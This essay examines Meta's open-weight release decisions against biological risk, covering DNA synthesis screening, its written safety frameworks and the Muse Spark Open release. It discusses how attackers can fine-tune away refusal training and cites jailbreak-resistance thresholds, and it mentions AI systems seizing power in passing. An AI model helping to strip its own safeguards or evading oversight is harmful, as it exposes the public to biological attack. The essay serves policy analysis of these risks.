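Zuckerberg's best argument on biology is that physical things are easier to control than knowledge. Patel's imagined user already had a smallpox sample. A model can explain why a sample didn't grow but can't supply one, and the only acknowledged stocks are in two high-security laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia.

For many other viruses, the more important control is on synthetic DNA, which laboratories order online from specialist companies. In synthesis screening, the company checks each order for dangerous genetic sequences and confirms that the customer has a legitimate reason for it. The company's position is similar to Meta's on its own networks, since it sees the request and can refuse it. A group of suppliers set up a consortium in 2009 to screen orders voluntarily.

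In June 2026 the heads of several AI companies asked US lawmakers to make nucleic acid synthesis screening compulsory. Their open letter came out on 3 June, according to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), and its main organisers were two think tanks, the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation. The signatories listed in the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) include Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, and executives of companies that make DNA.

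The signatories called the evidence on AI's present danger "genuinely mixed", but they thought AI might well make lack of knowledge less of an obstacle for would-be attackers. They wanted screening to cover the machines that make DNA as well as orders for it. They also asked suppliers to keep records, so that investigators could trace an attack to its source even if no single order had looked suspicious. They wrote that support for screening doesn't depend on any particular view of AI.

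The White House issued a new screening policy on 5 November. Anyone who receives federal money for life-sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen orders with tools that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. A buyer who breaks the rules can lose funding for up to five years. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls the policy a real improvement on the previous framework, which had no comparable checks or penalties.

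The policy won't be in full force until October 2027, and it covers only people and organisations with federal funding. Suppliers may choose to screen everyone, but they don't have to screen private customers, and those that sell only to private customers have little reason to pay for screening. Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could close the gap. The signatories had asked Congress to act in its current session, but by mid-November the Nuclear Threat Initiative was hoping for a combined law early in the next one.

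One country's rules also don't cover foreign suppliers. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes parallel efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that American rules could spread because foreign companies want to sell to American customers. That would be much quicker than a treaty, but companies that don't need the American market would have no incentive to comply. California is considering its own bill, AB 1864. *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, in The Scientist, argues for a single, properly enforced federal standard because differing state rules would be easy to get round.

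Technical progress is also making screening harder. The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. Yet Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, acknowledge that screening orders for gene-length DNA alone is no longer enough, and that AI agents may make many current screening methods inadequate without further fixes. They are optimistic about the fixes, but accept that screening could be less robust than they had hoped. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) cites a NIST warning that AI might also design dangerous sequences that current tools would miss.

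So physical controls may be easier than controlling knowledge, as Zuckerberg expects, but they are far from complete, and AI can weaken them too. They also don't favour open weights over closed ones, because screening stops a dangerous order whether the customer's advice came from Llama, a closed model or a textbook. Good screening would make an open release less risky, which is a reason to build it quickly but not a reason for Meta to release a dangerous model before the screening exists. The November policy places its duties on suppliers and buyers, not necessarily on AI developers.

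### The argument from Chinese models

A developer might use the marginal-risk argument to claim that withholding a model would achieve little if it is no better at biology than the strong Chinese open-weight models already available.

Zuckerberg has made related arguments, mostly about competition between countries. In the 2024 letter he said that closing American models would only disadvantage the United States and its allies, because China could steal the weights anyway. Miotti told TIME that Zuckerberg's answer to the theft of advanced AI was "to just give it to them for free". In the August 2026 essay Zuckerberg opposed restricting foreign open models and wanted American ones to become the best in the world. He also warned against restricting what individuals can do with AI, especially if other countries were less restrictive.

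The argument works for a model that adds nothing new. An American company whose model is weaker at virology than China's GLM-5.2 can reasonably say that withholding its model would protect hardly anyone. But the company would need to have compared the two models at virology, including after someone has altered them, because a Chinese model that is strong at coding or mathematics may not be strong at virology.

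The argument fails for a model that is clearly better at biology than anything already available, because withholding it delays access to that capability. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the best closed models have stayed about six months ahead of the best open-weight ones for several years, which would give people a chance to prepare for what open models could soon do. The post makes this point about AI systems seizing power, but the delay applies to biology as well. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* recounts that when Anthropic released its closed model Opus 4 in May 2025, it couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make bioweapons. With a six-month lag, open-weight models would have reached a similar level by about the end of that year.

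Six months is a long time in software, and *Some thoughts on open-source AI* suggests using it by requiring a period in which defenders could work with a new model before its developer released the weights. Zuckerberg's essay similarly proposes that AI companies give the government early versions of both closed and open models so that it can repair critical systems. In biology, six months might be enough to update screening tools or warn hospitals, but it isn't enough to build vaccine factories or even to bring the new American screening policy fully into force. A fixed delay designed for software would probably be too short for disease.

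In Open Forum, Wroe responds to the Chinese competition by proposing to negotiate with China about restraint. That would be difficult, and a general deal on AI may be out of reach while each government fears falling behind. Bioweapons may be the easiest place to start, because an epidemic started with the help of either country's models could kill people in both. If American companies treat every Chinese release as permission to publish something equally dangerous, Chinese companies can use the same excuse, and neither side will have much reason to stop first.

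## When Meta said it would withhold a model, and what it has done

No American law specifies when Meta must withhold a model's weights, so a lot depends on what the company has promised. It made its first promise in the 2024 interview, where Zuckerberg described when Meta would withhold a model. He was answering off the cuff and left many details unspecified.

### What Zuckerberg said in 2024

Zuckerberg told Patel that Meta would not open-source a model after "some qualitative change in what the thing is capable of" if it felt that release would be irresponsible. When Patel asked what sort of change he meant, Zuckerberg found that hard to answer in the abstract, because any product can behave badly, and he thought this was acceptable as long as the company could mitigate it. On its social networks, Meta had identified 18 or 19 categories of harm and built AI systems to catch them. He therefore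 cared less about how a model behaved than about "what things would we not be able to mitigate" afterwards.

Zuckerberg also had a commercial condition. Patel asked whether Meta would open-source a $10 billion model if tests had shown it to be totally safe. "As long as it's helping us then yeah," Zuckerberg said. He thought it probably would help, but he could imagine the model becoming "more of the product itself", which would make giving it away a harder decision. Meta might therefore withhold a safe model, so a model being closed doesn't show that Meta found anything dangerous in it.

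The safety condition leaves the decision to Meta and sets no measure for it, such as a test or a score. Zuckerberg said Meta would look at what outside researchers observed. But outsiders can study a model's weights only once they have them, so their findings would mostly help Meta decide whether to release the next model.

The biggest gap in Zuckerberg's test is whether a mitigation counts if users can remove it. If it does, Meta could release almost any model after training it to refuse dangerous requests. Otherwise, safety training counts for very little in an open release, and Meta has to ask how dangerous the model would be without it. About three minutes after Zuckerberg described the test, Patel pointed out that anyone can undo safety training. Zuckerberg conceded the point but never said whether such training would still count.

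Patel suggested a kind of testing that would have settled this. He assumed that the imaginary $10 billion model's testers could also fine-tune it, as an attacker could, and said he hoped this would happen with future models. Zuckerberg answered the question about money but didn't address the testing.

Near the end of the interview, Patel asked Meta to write down its limits. He said other labs had frameworks in which a specific finding would rule out open-sourcing a model, or even deploying it, and that a written rule would let Meta prepare and tell everyone else what to expect. Zuckerberg called this "a fair point on the existential risk side" but guessed that everyday harms such as fraud would remain the main problem for the next generation of models and perhaps the one after. Patel replied that Meta was a big company and could handle both.

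### The written rules

A month later Meta signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises by AI companies, and in February 2025 it published its Frontier AI Framework. In it, Meta (2025) listed three biological and chemical outcomes that it wanted to prevent:

- people with low or moderate skill getting hold of known weapons of medium impact
- highly skilled groups getting biological weapons as harmful as the worst known ones
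- highly skilled groups developing high-impact biological weapons with new capabilities

For each outcome, Meta described "threat scenarios", or ways a model might help bring it about. One scenario, very close to Patel's smallpox example, involved small groups without much skill reliably carrying out complex laboratory procedures. For this scenario, one of the abilities Meta would look for in a model was interpreting scientific images.

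Meta then sorted models into three risk levels. It revised the levels in April 2026 in a second version of the document, called the Advanced AI Scaling Framework.

| Risk level | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, and Meta can't mitigate the risk. Stop development. | Further development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta can't mitigate the risk. Develop with mitigations. |
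| High | The model gives significant uplift towards a scenario. Do not release. | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario. Deploy with mitigations. |
| Moderate (2026: "moderate or lower") | No significant uplift. Release. | The model could not substantially contribute to a scenario. Deploy. |

The 2025 version contained a written rule but not the concrete finding Patel had asked for. Meta explained that the science was too immature for a fixed measure of uplift, so senior decision-makers would approve the final assessment. The framework also covered only models that matched or exceeded the most advanced ones available, so it excluded a less advanced model even if that model was good enough at biology to be dangerous.

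Meta also didn't settle the question about removable mitigations. It promised to test models with the tools an attacker might add to them. But the first example in its list of mitigations was fine-tuning, and Meta didn't explain how that mitigation would protect anyone once users could fine-tune the model themselves.

Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes the April version as "significantly updated and more rigorous", which is partly fair. A model "uniquely enables" an attack only if the attack wouldn't happen without that model, so if two models could each enable it, neither qualifies. A model "substantially contributes" if it is a material factor, a much easier standard to meet. The new version also covers any model that is likely to be more capable in a dangerous field than Meta's earlier ones, or that was trained with at least 10^26 operations.

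However, the current version no longer includes "Stop development" and "Do not release". At the high risk level, the change is smaller than it looks. Under the 2025 version, staff were already supposed to reduce such a model's risk to moderate, and could presumably then release it. But the default in 2025 was to withhold the model, whereas Meta now plans to release it once the safeguards are good enough, so the decision depends much more on what counts as a safeguard.

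In its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta finally said it would consider "adversaries capable of modifying model behavior through continued training" when testing the safeguards on an open-weight release. Before releasing weights, it would also carry out "domain-specific capability training", which means training the model to be better at the dangerous subject to estimate how good an attacker could make it. This is the stricter reading of Zuckerberg's 2024 test, and close to what Patel had hoped for. If Meta follows the rule, it can't use ordinary refusals to justify releasing a model that would be dangerous without them.

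Other parts of the document are harder to apply to open weights. Meta promised tighter control of access to the weights of any high-risk model, to stop people from stealing or tampering with them. It could publish the weights only after mitigations had reduced the risk. But if the main mitigation is safety training that an attacker can reverse, publishing the safer version comes close to publishing the original.

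Meta also gave an example of the refusal scores it would accept, as part of its assessment, from a model above the lowest risk level. On BioTIER, a test from SecureBio, the model should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time when testers use typical attacks. Meta said it might require more where the way it deployed a model increased the risk, and releasing the weights would seem to increase it.

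The new version also changed the baseline for marginal risk. In 2025, an outcome counted only if nobody could already achieve it with existing tools. The 2026 version compares the outcome with what people could do without general-purpose AI. This helps when there is a long series of releases, because earlier AI models no longer raise the baseline. But Meta still defines an uplift study as one whose control group may use existing AI models, so earlier models could still raise the baseline in those studies.

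Meta replaced the laboratory scenario closest to Patel's example with one about making low-impact attacks more harmful, and didn't list this among the key changes in its change log. Another scenario still covers unskilled groups succeeding at complex biological work. But the earlier wording was more useful because it described the dangerous ability more precisely.

### Closed models and the return to open weights

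Meta's decisions over the same period are harder to explain by safety alone. In July 2025 Zuckerberg published a letter about superintelligence, AI more capable than people. He wrote that it would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would need to be careful about what it open-sourced. The Decoder took this as a sign that Meta might not release its most advanced models the way it had released Llama. Zuckerberg gave this safety reason for holding models back before Meta changed its practice.

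The change came in April 2026 with Muse Spark, the first of a new family of models. Users could access it through Meta's assistant but couldn't download it. Fortune (2026) described it as primarily an in-house tool, "at least for the moment". *Life After Llama* interpreted the change as preparation to compete with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for business customers. By July, according to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, the company was offering a newer version, Muse Spark 1.1, to outside developers through a paid application programming interface, as its rivals do with their models.

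This is very close to the case Zuckerberg had imagined in 2024, in which the model becomes the product. A company that sells access to a model has a commercial reason not to give the weights away. The letter's safety concerns may also have mattered, but the commercial reason would have been enough without them.

In his August 2026 essay, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon", now that its Superintelligence Labs were operating. This attributes the pause to the state of the organisation rather than to a danger that Meta had since learned to control. He also wrote that even a two-month lead over competitors was "incredibly valuable", which is a reason to keep the best model closed for a while. Fortune (2026) linked the return to open weights with competition from Chinese companies, and noted that Llama had given Meta influence over other developers,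 although its rivals earned more from closed models.

Meta began its return to open weights with a small model, the 30-billion-parameter Muse Glimmer, which it released that month. The model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B*, puts its chemical and biological risk at the lowest of three levels. A low rating is the best basis for releasing a model's weights, provided it reflects what the model can do after an attacker has trained it. If the model can still give little dangerous help at that point, safety doesn't depend on its refusals holding.

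Meta was less forthcoming about its larger models. When it released Muse Spark 1.3 on 2 September, it would not say whether it would open the weights, according to Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. In mid-October it introduced a stronger model, Muse Wonder, and kept it closed. Three days later it published the weights of a weaker model, Muse Spark Open. This choice would make equal sense for a company worried about new capabilities or one protecting its most valuable product.

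### Muse Spark Open

Muse Spark Open is a much more serious test of Meta's conditions than Muse Glimmer. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes an 816-billion-parameter model that can work with images as well as text. It runs on two high-end Apple desktop computers, so a user doesn't need a cloud company that might notice what they are doing. Fine-tuning the model takes considerably more computing power than running it, but one capable group could do it and share the result.

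Meta gave the model extra safety training because its weights would be open. Meta reported "strong safeguards across risk categories measured" and said the model had met the release thresholds in a newer document, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. In the announcement, Meta refers readers to the model card for detailed results and promises a full evaluation report "soon".

Extra safety training is an odd protection to lead with, because it is the one Patel said people could remove. The same announcement even recommends software for training the model further.

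The model's risk before Meta added the extra training matters most. If the model couldn't substantially help with a biological attack at that point, the training is a sensible precaution and the release doesn't depend on it. If it could, Meta released it because it believed the safeguards would hold, and they would have to hold against someone retraining the model. Meta doesn't say in the announcement which was the case.

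Meta also gives no biology results in the announcement and doesn't say whether testers fine-tuned the model. Under the April framework, they should have trained it in the dangerous subjects before release. If they did, Meta would have good reason to say so, because such a test would directly answer the objection. OpenAI published the results of such a test on gpt-oss in 2025.

In April Meta promised to publish a safety report in connection with each major release, and to update the report promptly when a closed model became an open one. The timing is also a problem because, even if the full report on Muse Spark Open is thorough, nobody can recall the weights if readers find a fault in it. Outsiders have another reason to want the details first, because Meta had admitted, as Fortune recounted in April, that it used specialised, unreleased versions of Llama 4 to get better benchmark scores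 than the public version did.

Meta could still make a reasonable case based on marginal risk. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, called Muse Spark Open the strongest American open model "by quite some margin" but placed it behind the best Chinese ones. If those models are also better at biology, releasing Muse Spark Open may have added little risk, but Meta would need to publish a biology comparison to show this.

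### Waiting for harmful examples

Zuckerberg's 2024 condition required a judgement before release. In the August 2026 essay, by contrast, he wrote about biological and chemical risk that "if we begin to see harmful examples emerge", then "we should adjust our strategy". He was discussing strategy in general, and he also wanted labs to keep reducing the risk in their models, so he wasn't ruling out testing before release. But the essay suggests that he would need to see harm before he reconsidered openness.

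Waiting for examples works fairly well for fraud, because the first cases are usually small and a company can use them to improve its defences. With a contagious virus, the first example might be the catastrophe, and changing strategy afterwards would not remove the weights already in circulation.

The essay improves on the 2024 interview by saying who should judge releases. Zuckerberg wrote that neither he nor anyone else should decide alone. Under the April framework, the chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, whom Meta had hired for the lab that builds the models, had to approve deployment. Zuckerberg now promised to give Meta's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to review whether each release met them.

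That could be a real check, because the directors don't have to win a race against other labs to do their jobs well. But Zuckerberg didn't say in the essay whether they could block a release, finish their review before Meta released the weights, or have their own biologists to advise them, and the strength of the check depends on those details. He acknowledged that Meta is a founder-controlled company, so he has great influence over who sits on the board. Meta didn't mention the directors when it announced Muse Spark Open two months later.

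Meta has also signed a voluntary accord at the White House that provides for external audits and for scrutiny by company boards, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The administration was considering making the accord binding. An audit of an open-weight model would be most useful if the auditors could fine-tune the model themselves and report to the directors before Meta published the weights.
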